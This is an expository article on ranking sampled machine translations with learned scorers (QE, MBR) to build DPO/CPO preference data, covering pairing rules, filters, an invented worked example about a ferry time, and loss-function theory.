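# Ranking sampled translations with a learned scorer to make preference data for fine-tuning language models

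## Translation models, learned scorers and preference training

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text from one language into another. Large language models now do much of this work, and developers can improve them by fine-tuning, which means training them further on translation examples. One kind of fine-tuning uses pairs of translations of the same source text, with the better one marked. Having people mark them is slow and expensive, so developers often use a scorer, a second model trained to predict human judgements. They sample several translations of a source, rank them by score, and use the ranking to choose which translation to encourage and which to discourage. The translation model learns to translate better if the scores follow human judgement, but otherwise it only learns to produce translations that score well.

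### Learning from references

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the source text and the tokens produced so far. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *MT-RewardTree*, describe translation as a chain of such decisions, each of which adds one token to the text. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the step probabilities:

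$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the source, $y$ is the translation, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before that position, and $T$ is the translation's length in tokens. The model is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Drawing tokens at random according to the model's probabilities gives a different translation on most runs. Several translations of one source, sampled this way to be compared with each other, are called candidates.

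The default fine-tuning method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer gathers source texts $x$, each with a human translation $y$ called the reference, and adjusts $\theta$ to minimise $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The loss falls as the model gives each reference token a higher probability.

A sentence may have many valid translations, some better than others, as *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) points out, but SFT with one reference per source pulls the model towards a single one. The loss also doesn't account for how much an error matters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) made this criticism about summaries, noting that imitation treats a made-up fact and a harmless choice between synonyms as the same kind of deviation.

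References contain mistakes, too. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) describe a Chinese sentence about a man named Martelly and Haiti's provisional electoral council, the CEP. The human-written English reference, "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", leaves out both Haiti and the council's name. GPT-4's translation included both. SFT on this example trains the model to leave them out. Xu and colleagues argue that SFT therefore caps a model at the quality of its training data. That may be a little too strong, since a model that imitates thousands of translations need not copy every mistake in them, but nothing in the loss rewards it for doing better than its references. SFT also includes no examples of what to avoid, such as a nearly right translation labelled as the worse of two.

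### How people judge translations

Most of the human judgements behind today's scorers come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which has run competitions with human evaluation since 2006. Translations can't be checked against a complete list of correct answers, because the set of correct translations is "large and usually unknown" (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021, *Experts, Errors, and Context*). WMT's evaluators first rated meaning and fluency on separate scales, then ranked competing outputs, and later used direct assessment (DA), which became the official method in 2017 (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024, *Error Span Annotation*).

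In direct assessment, an annotator scores each translation from 0 to 100. This is quick and needs no specialist, but it can mislead. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-examine ten sets of English-to-German translations from WMT 2020, three of them by humans. One of the human sets had come last under WMT's own ratings. When the professionals marked individual errors, it came third, behind the other two human sets.

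The professionals were using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which an annotator highlights every error and gives it a category, such as accuracy or style, and a severity. In the version that Freitag and colleagues proposed, a minor error adds 1 point to the score, or 0.1 if it is a punctuation error, a major error adds 5, and a passage too garbled to analyse gets 25. Annotators mark at most five errors in a segment, WMT's unit of a sentence or paragraph, so scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 25. A segment with one major and two minor errors scores 7. The weight of 5 is a convention. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and kept the one that best combined stable rankings with the ability to distinguish between systems. A scorer trained on MQM data learns this relative weighting of a mistranslation and an awkward phrase.

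MQM needs trained experts, and Kocmi and colleagues put its cost per segment at up to ten times that of direct assessment. Their own protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), is a compromise in which annotators mark error spans as minor or major without categorizing them, then give an overall score from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. In one of their examples, "I've entered the burrata dimension" was translated into German with the verb for entering data, and the annotator gave the translation 70. WMT used ESA in 2026, and *In the Blind* (2026) reports that annotators marked 561,481 error spans in the output of 48 systems.

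Annotators agree fairly well on whole systems. Kocmi and colleagues compared 13 sets of English-to-German translations, and both ESA and a new round of MQM put 94.9% of the 78 possible pairs in the same order as WMT's earlier MQM scores. Annotators agree much less on single segments. The new MQM round found 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's annotators had found 3.37. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried showing annotators several translations side by side. With three on the screen, the time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17 on a 100-point scale. That gap is still large, and it matters for preference data because a preference between two candidates is a judgement about a single segment.

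### Scorers

The oldest automatic metrics count overlap with a reference translation. BLEU counts the word sequences that a candidate shares with the reference, and chrF does the same with character sequences. Both take little compute, but they give lower scores to good translations that use different words. For example, a candidate that spells out "Provisional Electoral Council" overlaps less with the flawed Martelly reference than one that repeats the reference's omission.

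Learned metrics replace the counting with a neural network trained on human judgements. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) introduced an influential one in *COMET*. A pretrained multilingual model converts the source, the candidate and the reference each into a vector (a list of numbers). COMET combines the vectors through products and differences, and a small network turns the result into a score. Training minimises the squared difference between that score and the human one. Google's MetricX follows the same principle. *MetricX-24* (2024) describes training in two stages, first on DA ratings and then on MQM scores. The resulting scorer gives scores from 0 to 25, where lower is better. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, rebuilt it on Gemma 3, an openly available language model with 12 billion parameters. As in earlier versions, they added artificial bad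 translations to the training data, including fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because WMT's real data contain too few such examples.

A quality estimation (QE) scorer takes only the source and the candidate as input, without a reference. CometKiwi (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) is a QE scorer trained with squared error on DA and MQM scores. Some newer scorers, such as xCOMET (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) and MetricX-25, run with or without a reference. xCOMET can also use the reference without the source, and it marks probable error spans as well as giving a score.

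Quality estimation (QE) is useful for making training data because it works on any text in the source language, with no human translation needed, and a bad reference cannot lower a good candidate's score. However, without a human translation to compare against, the scorer can detect a fluent but wrong candidate only from what it has learned about the two languages. A good scorer can also become less reliable over time. *North Small Translate* (Cohere, 2026) reports that xCOMET and MetricX no longer track human evaluation well, and uses a general-purpose language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge instead.

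### Scorers trained on ratings and scorers trained on pairs

CometKiwi, xCOMET, MetricX and the main version of COMET all learn by regression, which means they are trained to predict the score an annotator gave. A scorer can also learn from data that record only which of two translations people rated higher. The COMET paper included an early scorer of this kind, trained to place the better translation's vector closer than the worse one's to the vectors of the source and the reference.

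Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, use the approach that is standard for language models in general, the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives every translation $y$ of a source $x$ a hidden score $r(x, y)$ and sets the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

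where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scorer to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $y_w$ the translation that people preferred and $y_l$ the other. Only differences count. Adding 10 to the score of every translation of a source changes nothing, so the formula by itself gives no way to compare translations of two different sources.

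The argument for training on pairs is that ratings are noisy. Tan and Monz cite agreement between MQM annotators of 0.2 to 0.45 on Kendall's tau, a measure on which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A harsh annotator and a lenient one may still put two translations in the same order. However, the pairwise loss keeps falling as the gap between scores widens, so ReMedy's scores grew without limit until Tan and Monz penalised values outside the range from −3 to 3. They then compared ReMedy with a regression-trained COMET model built on the same pretrained network. ReMedy ordered 85.8% of system pairs as people did, and the COMET model 82.8%. On single segments the figures were 55.4% and 54.5%. Preference data are made at the segment level, where the gain was small, perhaps because ReMedy derives its pairs from the same noisy ratings.

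### Training on a learned judge's preferences

Training a language model against a learned judge became prominent through work on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post and collected 64,832 such comparisons. They trained a reward model on these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. Then they used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce text that receives a high reward, to raise the reward model's score. This procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a model ten times larger that was trained only by imitation.

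RLHF needs several models at once and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains on preference pairs alone, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For translation, a preference pair is a source text $x$ with a chosen translation $y_w$ and a rejected translation $y_l$.

The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the starting model. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of drift. For any reward $r$, the best possible model under this goal has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each translation by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned that relation around. The reward of a translation then equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained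 model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends on the source alone. In the Bradley-Terry formula only differences between rewards matter, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the translation model itself. It is easiest to read in two steps. First, let $g(y)$ be the difference between a translation's log-probability under the model in training and under the starting model:

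$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss on one preference pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$. The model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the same model before preference training; the literature calls it the reference model, a name that has nothing to do with reference translations. A positive $g(y)$ means that training has made the translation more probable than it was under the frozen copy, a negative one that training has made it less so. A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to that copy.

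At the start of training the two models are identical, so $g$ is 0 for both translations and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen translation by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. The two values of $g$ then differ by 5. Multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 0.5, and the loss drops to about 0.47. Each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen translation up and that of the rejected one down, and the push is strongest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. But the loss depends only on the difference, so it would also be 0.47 if the chosen translation's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected one's by 6. Agrawal and colleagues warn that this can happen in translation, where the two texts often differ very little. It is one reason why Xu and colleagues' variant, contrastive preference optimization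 (CPO), adds an imitation term on the chosen translation.

Neither RLHF nor DPO requires a particular judge to choose the preferred output. Researchers working on summarization had to collect comparisons and train a judge from scratch. In translation, WMT had been gathering ratings for years, and good scorers trained on them were free to download. xCOMET was trained on about a million DA ratings in 36 language pairs and 176,000 MQM samples. Human preference pairs were scarcer, and Xu and colleagues had only about a thousand, in two translation directions. Agrawal and colleagues paid one linguist per language pair to rate 1,000 translations, and each linguist took 10 to 11 hours. They then used a scorer to build a dataset of 18,000 source texts with up to six candidate translations each, which would have taken the linguists roughly a thousand hours to rate at the same pace.

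## How candidates are sampled, scored and paired

Published methods for generating preference data automatically differ at every step, from choosing the source texts to the final filtering, and these differences affect which translations the model learns to prefer.

### Choosing source texts

Although QE works on any text in the source language, some developers start from test sets, which are small and fairly clean. Xu and colleagues used FLORES-200, a multilingual benchmark with 2,009 sentences for each translation direction. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used only the source sentences from older test sets. Others get more sentences from the web. Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, had only 1,000 English sentences with Japanese references for fine-tuning,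 so they added 200,000 English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Web text needs cleaning because a garbled source may have no good translation, and the scorer would then be ranking guesses. Agrawal and colleagues collected about 1,000 segments per language, all published after July 2022, and removed those with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. They read samples to set a threshold for each language that would filter out strings of numbers and repeated words. Test sets can also contain flawed sources. The linguist who rated Chinese-to-English translations for them marked up to a quarter of the WMT 2023 source sentences as problematic.

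### Generating candidates

Candidates usually come from sampling the same model repeatedly. Two settings control how much the samples vary. Temperature, written $\tau$, raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the next word after "The last ferry" could be "leaves", "departs" or "drives", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so more samples will use "leaves". A temperature of 1 keeps the original probabilities. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. With $p = 0.8$, it keeps "leaves" and "departs" and removes "drives". A related method, epsilon sampling, removes every token whose probability is below a fixed value.

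There is no standard number of candidates or set of sampling settings. Yang and colleagues sampled 8, 16 or 32 candidates per source at a temperature of 0.7. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, sampled 50 with a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CRPO*, sampled 64 with both temperature and top-p at 0.9. Finkelstein and colleagues sampled up to 256, using epsilon sampling with a cut-off of 0.02. Developers of general-purpose models often use far fewer. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes four responses per prompt.

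These settings trade diversity against quality. If the samples vary too little, the chosen and rejected translations are nearly the same text. In one training pair from *CLewR* (2026), the translations differ only in that one has "safeguard public health, and improve" and the other has "protecting public health and improving". It is hard to say which is better, and a scorer's preference between them may be noise. If the samples vary too much, many are bad, and a model learns little from rejecting a translation it would rarely produce. Sampling more candidates improves the best one, but it also makes the scorer more likely to pick a translation it overrates.

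Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, gives one translation per model, so developers who use it need several models to get variety. Agrawal and colleagues took greedy outputs from up to six systems, partly because repeated sampling from such large models would have been hard to scale up. For each source, Xu and colleagues pooled the human reference with one translation each from GPT-4 and ALMA, the model they wanted to improve. Pooled candidates can include better translations than the model could produce alone. However, they also differ in style, and a ranking may reflect which system produced a translation as much as how good it is. In Agrawal and colleagues' data, NLLB-54B alone produced about 46% of the rejected translations. Candidates that all come from the model in training avoid this problem.

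### Scoring the candidates

The simplest method is to run a QE scorer once on each candidate, so 256 candidates take 256 runs.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) scoring compares the candidates with one another instead. It takes a metric $u(y, y')$ that normally measures a translation $y$ against a human reference $y'$, and puts the other candidates in the reference's place. With $n$ candidates, the score of candidate $y_i$ is its average similarity to the rest:

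$$S(y_i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

Yang et al. and Finkelstein et al. also include each candidate's similarity to itself and divide by $n$, which leaves the ranking unchanged if every candidate has the same similarity to itself. The method's name comes from decision theory. Nobody knows the correct translation, so the method uses the model's samples to represent the translations that might be correct, and favours the candidate with the smallest expected loss across them.

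The metric has to compare every candidate with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. For 256 candidates, the metric makes 65,280 comparisons, while a QE scorer runs 256 times.

Both teams used BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference without using the source. MBR scoring with BLEURT therefore favours candidates that resemble the other samples. If most samples contain the same mistake, it lowers their scores only slightly, while a correct translation in unusual words scores badly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this risk, that the metric could favour a consensus among similar but undesirable translations. A QE scorer does use the source. When Finkelstein and colleagues scored the same 256 candidates by both methods, they got two different rankings.

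Many developers average several scorers. Xu and colleagues averaged versions of CometKiwi and xCOMET with about 10 billion parameters, and Cui and colleagues averaged versions with 3.5 billion. Averaging helps when the scorers make different mistakes. CometKiwi and xCOMET were trained on much the same human ratings, so they probably share some mistakes that averaging can't remove.

When reference translations are available, the scorer can use them. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, averaged two reference-based COMET scores, one for the sentence alone and one that includes the surrounding document as context.

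### Pairing rules

Eight candidates can form 28 different pairs, and 64 can form 2,016. A pairing rule decides which of them go into the training data.

The most common rule takes the best candidate as chosen and the worst as rejected, which gives one pair per source. Xu and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues both did this and ignored the candidates in between. Judges that give round-number scores often produce ties, which the LLM-jp-4 developers handled by picking one of the top-scoring responses at random, along with up to two of the lowest-scoring ones.

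Yang and colleagues tried three more rules on their MBR rankings. One adds the middle candidate and makes two pairs, best over middle and middle over worst. Another pairs each candidate with the next one down, which yields $n-1$ pairs. The last uses a stride, a fixed number of places to move down the ranking. With a stride of 2, the first candidate is preferred to the third, the third to the fifth, and so on. Yang and colleagues introduced the stride so the model would not have to learn distinctions between translations with similar ranks.

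Developers can address the same problem directly by keeping only pairs whose scores differ by more than a threshold, however many pairs that is. RS-DPO, a method for general language models, does this, and Cui and colleagues adapted it to translation. They found that the number of pairs a single threshold keeps varies widely by language. A gap of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 kept about three pairs per source for English to Chinese, but left four out of five sources with no pair for English to German. Developers can also require a gap on more than one quality. *NaturalFlow* (2026), which describes a speech translation system that needs to avoid long pauses, required the chosen candidate to have both better translation quality and less silence than the rejected one, because selecting only for unbroken speech would have made the translations less accurate.

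Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found where the model's greedy translation would rank among the 50 samples, then took the chosen translation from a set number of places above it and the rejected one from a set number of places below. Changing these two distances let them control the quality of the chosen and rejected translations separately. The greedy translations averaged 93.1 on xCOMET. The three sets of chosen translations averaged 93.6, 95.8 and 98.2, and the three sets of rejected ones averaged 75.4, 84.5 and 92.2. Combining each chosen set with each rejected set gave nine datasets.

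Cui and colleagues also considered how probable each translation already is under the model. They always take the highest-scoring candidate as $y_w$, then look for the rejected candidate $y_l$ with the largest value of

$$\big[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big] \cdot \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the scorer's score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. The first bracket is the score gap. The second is positive only if the model gives the worse translation a higher probability than the better one. The rule drops pairs for which the second bracket is negative, on the reasoning that a model has little to learn from a pair it already ranks correctly. A variant adds the two terms, with a weight of 50 on the score gap.

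Some rules pair translations generated from different inputs. Li and colleagues generated two translations of each sentence on its own and two with the preceding text as context. They paired the better translation with the worse one within each condition, then paired the best of all four with both translations from the other condition. The model can then learn when context helps.

### Filters

A scorer may not recognise a failed output, so developers also need checks that don't depend on the scorer. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, for example, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) found that the models they tested often mixed words from other languages, such as Chinese, into Icelandic translations of English text. When a version of CometKiwi chose from more candidates, every learned metric they used for evaluation rose, even though BLEU and chrF++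 fell for all but the largest model. An automatic language identifier can catch many of these mixed-language outputs with little computation.

Candidates that copy the source text need a separate check, because a scorer that matches meaning across languages could rate an untranslated sentence highly. Counting the words that the source and the candidate share is usually enough to find these copies, and counting repeated phrases finds outputs stuck in a loop. Agrawal and colleagues dropped NLLB-54B for Chinese-to-English and Korean-to-English translation because it so often produced text unrelated to the source.

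Length is harder to set rules for. The LLM-jp-4 developers removed any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not learn to prefer a response for its length. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which also covers a general-purpose model, required the chosen answer to be the longer one. For translation, it makes more sense to compare each candidate's length with that of its source. Finkelstein and colleagues applied this check to the human translations used to train their base model, removing pairs with a length ratio above 1.5. The right limit depends on the two languages and on how the model tokenizes them.

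A candidate that fails a check may still be useful as the rejected half of a pair. *CantoneseLLM v2* applies its eligibility rules only to the chosen half. This keeps examples of failures in the data, but if failed candidates always rank last, pairing the best candidate with the worst will put them in many of the pairs.

### A worked example

This example and its scores are invented. The German source is "Die letzte Fähre fährt um halb sieben, also beeilt euch." It tells several people that the last ferry leaves at half past six, so they should hurry. "Halb sieben" looks like "half seven" but means 6:30. A model produces five candidates, and an annotator marks their errors using the MQM weights of 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one.

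| | Candidate | MQM points | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The last ferry leaves at half past six, so hurry up. | 0 | 0.89 |
| B | The last ferry leaves at half past seven, so hurry up. | 5 | 0.91 |
| C | The final ferry departs at 6:30, so be quick. | 0 | 0.86 |
| D | The last ferry drives at half past six, so hurry yourselves. | 2 | 0.68 |
| E | The last ferry leaves at half past six. | 5 | 0.79 |

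B reads well but gives the wrong time, and the scorer does not detect the error. D gives the right time, but in clumsy English. E leaves out the request to hurry. The QE ranking is B, A, C, E, D.

For MBR scoring, the metric gives these similarities. (Real learned metrics can give slightly different values when the two texts swap roles.)

| | A | B | C | D | E | MBR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
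| A | – | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| B | 0.90 | – | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.750 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.66 | – | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.670 |
| D | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.64 | – | 0.70 | 0.730 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.70 | – | 0.705 |

A's score, for example, is (0.90 + 0.76 + 0.84 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.825. The MBR ranking is A, B, D, E, C.

The next table shows the pairs that each rule produces, with the chosen translation first. An asterisk marks a pair that the annotator's points would reverse.

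| Rule | Pairs from QE scores | Pairs from MBR scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | B > D* | A > C (tie) |
| Best, middle, worst | B > C*, C > D | A > D, D > C* |
| Consecutive | B > A*, A > C (tie), C > E, E > D* | A > B, B > D*, D > E, E > C* |
| Stride of 2 | B > C*, C > D | A > D, D > C* |
| Gap above 0.15 | B > D*, A > D, C > D | A > C (tie) |

With only five candidates, a stride of 2 happens to give the same pairs as the rule that adds the middle candidate.

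Pairing the best candidate with the worst by QE score produces a single, mislabelled pair, which trains the model to prefer a wrong time in good English to the right time in bad English. The pair B > A is worse. The two sentences are identical up to "half past", so the probabilities of those words cancel in the DPO loss. The words after the time are also identical, and their probabilities nearly cancel. Almost all of the update therefore goes into making "seven" more probable and "six" less probable.

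MBR scoring puts A first because four of the five candidates have the right time. If most of them had contained "half past seven", it could easily have ranked a translation with the wrong time first. It also ranks C last, although C has no errors, because C uses different words from the others. Training on the pair A > C then pushes the model away from a good translation.

The minimum gap removes B > A from the QE pairs but keeps B > D, because the scores of B and D are far enough apart. Cui and colleagues' rule keeps B > A and drops B > D if A is the only candidate with a higher probability than B under the model. The rule selects pairs that the model and the scorer rank in opposite orders, on the assumption that the model's order is wrong, but here the scorer's is. In a larger set of candidates, a rejected translation with a bigger score gap might replace A, but B would still be the chosen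 one.

The usual filters would not remove B, because it is in the right language and has a normal length. Comparing the digits in the source and the translation would catch many wrong numbers, but not this one, because the time is written in words.

### Other uses of the same ranking

The simplest alternative to training on a ranking is reranking, or best-of-N, which picks the best candidate each time someone needs a translation. In the example, with QE scores, the user would get B. The model stays the same, so the system has to generate and score a new set of candidates for each sentence. Tan and colleagues tried up to 1,024 candidates per source. Four annotators rated 50 English-to-Japanese segments, and the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 45.7 to 62.2 out of 100 when CometKiwi picked from that many candidates. A 72-billion-parameter model scored 69.4 with a single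 translation. The smaller models need much less memory, but every translation requires the extra computation.

A developer can avoid repeating that computation by fine-tuning on the winners. Finkelstein and colleagues call this MBR fine-tuning or QE fine-tuning, depending on the scoring method. It is ordinary SFT with the best candidate in place of a human reference. In the example, the model would learn to imitate B, but the training data would leave out the other four candidates, so it would not learn that A came a close second or what a bad translation looks like. Yang and colleagues point to this limitation in explaining their method, which uses DPO on ranked pairs so that the model learns the ranking as well as the winner.

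The method in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) can keep more than one candidate per source. In the "grow" step, the model generates many translations of each source. In the "improve" step, it trains on all translations, generated or human, that score above a threshold. The threshold then rises, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 and then 0.9, and the model trains again on a smaller and better set before the next grow step. A threshold of 0.85 would keep A, B and C from the example. Unlike QE fine-tuning, ReST can skip a source whose candidates all score badly, but it also discards the bad translations without training against them.

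Online reinforcement learning uses the most information. The model generates new candidates throughout training, the scorer scores them immediately, and each update depends on the size of the scores. A (0.89) and B (0.91) would get almost the same treatment, and D would get less encouragement. A preference pair records only the order, so DPO has the same target for B > A, where the scores differ by 0.02, as for B > D, where they differ by 0.23. Preference pairs also go out of date because they come from a fixed set of candidates. After some training, the model may no longer produce the translations it is learning to avoid.

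Online training requires running the scorer continually on new text, which is one reason Gulcehre and colleagues prefer fixed batches of data. Another is that people can inspect a fixed batch before the model trains on it. For example, someone who reads German might notice that a translation gives the wrong time for a ferry that leaves at half past six.

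## What theory predicts about training on a scorer's choices

Fairly simple mathematics can estimate how many labels are wrong and what a model learns from them. This is useful because nobody checks 18,000 pairs by hand for mistakes like the wrong ferry time. The training loss also matters, because it can make a model less likely to produce a good translation even when the label is right.

### From DPO to CPO

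Xu and colleagues wanted to drop DPO's frozen copy of the model, because holding two models doubles the memory and running both doubles the processing time. They replaced the frozen model with a uniform one, which gives every translation the same probability. The two frozen-model terms in the DPO loss are then equal and cancel, leaving

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)]\big)$$

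Removing the frozen copy changes which pairs affect training most at first. In DPO, every pair starts with a loss of 0.69 because the model and its copy assign the same probabilities. Without the copy, the starting loss depends on the model's own probabilities. Suppose the chosen translation has a log-probability of −9 and the rejected one −6, perhaps because the rejected one is shorter. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 0.85 and falls to 0.69 only when the two are equally probable. Training therefore pushes hardest at first on pairs where the model assigns the rejected translation a higher probability. Some of that difference in probability comes from length, since every extra token lowers a translation's probability. In DPO, the extra token also lowers the probability under the frozen copy, which cancels most of the effect.

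Xu and colleagues justify the replacement with a theorem. Let $\pi_w$ be an ideal model that exactly matches the distribution of preferred translations. If the frozen model in DPO is $\pi_w$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta; \pi_w) + C \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}}$$

where $C$ does not depend on the model in training. Reducing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}}$ therefore lowers a ceiling on the DPO loss. But in ordinary DPO the frozen model is the starting model, not an ideal one, so the theorem doesn't cover the loss that most people use.

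Another problem with the proof is that it sets $\pi_w(y_w \mid x) = 1$, so the ideal model always produces the chosen translation. The rejected translation then has probability 0, and $C$, which contains the logarithm of that probability, is minus infinity. Letting the probability approach 0 makes the inequality hold, but the left-hand side then has no minimum, and an upper bound on it gives little information about where training should end up. The assumption is also strange for translation, because a source usually has many good translations. The case for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}}$ rests mostly on its results in practice.

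Like the DPO loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}}$ can fall while the chosen translation becomes less probable. Xu and colleagues therefore require the trained model to stay close to $\pi_w$ on the chosen translations. Under the same assumption that $\pi_w(y_w \mid x) = 1$, this requirement turns into the ordinary SFT loss, and the full CPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}} - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

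Li and colleagues were still using this formula in 2026.

CPO's imitation term pushes up the chosen translation's log-probability with a strength of 1. The preference term also pushes it up, and pushes the rejected translation's log-probability down, with a strength of at most $\beta$, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.1. As written, CPO is therefore mostly SFT on the scorer's winners, with a weak push away from its losers. But if the code averages the imitation term over tokens, that term's strength drops to about 0.03 for a 30-token translation, and the preference term can dominate. Xu and colleagues also added the imitation term to ordinary DPO and got results close to CPO's, which suggests that the imitation term matters more than the uniform model does.

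### Nearly identical translations

A short calculation shows how the chosen translation can lose probability when the two texts differ very little, as Agrawal and colleagues warned. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which a change of parameters raises each one fastest. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $h_w - h_l$, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

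$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \propto |h_w|^2 - h_w \cdot h_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \propto h_w \cdot h_l - |h_l|^2$$

If the translations have little in common, $h_w \cdot h_l$ is small, so the chosen one becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable. If they are nearly identical, their gradients point in almost the same direction. Suppose the chosen translation's gradient has length 1, the rejected one's has length 1.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, which makes the product 1.35. The chosen translation's log-probability then changes by −0.35 and the rejected one's by −0.90. Both fall, but the loss still improves because the rejected one falls further. Gradients tend to be longer for less probable text, so both are most likely to fall when the model already ranks the pair correctly. If the lengths were swapped, both would rise.

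Experiments on general language tasks are consistent with this. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step on one pair also raised the probability of reworded versions of the chosen response. If a rejected translation is a rewording of the chosen one, training would push its probability both up and down. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after full DPO training and found that the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell on test prompts.

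The harm depends on which responses gain the probability that the chosen response loses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement and describes it as benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one. A translation model that swaps one good wording for another is no worse. But in the paper's experiments with single-token answers, when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the chosen one.

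The DPO loss alone doesn't determine which responses gain probability. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a minimal example with three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other $y_2$ to $y_1$. A model that splits its probability evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$ minimises the loss, but so does one that puts almost all of it on $y_3$, which appears in neither pair. They also argue that some fall in the chosen response's probability is normal. Developers have usually just fine-tuned the frozen reference model on the chosen responses, so almost any movement away from it lowers the average log-probability of those responses. In their experiments, quality improved at first as this log-probability fell, and declined only later.

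Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *X-ALMA*, a translation model for 50 languages, call the problem over-rejection. Their answer is to weaken the push against the rejected translation when the pair is similar:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ell_w - w\,\ell_l\,]\big) - \ell_w$$

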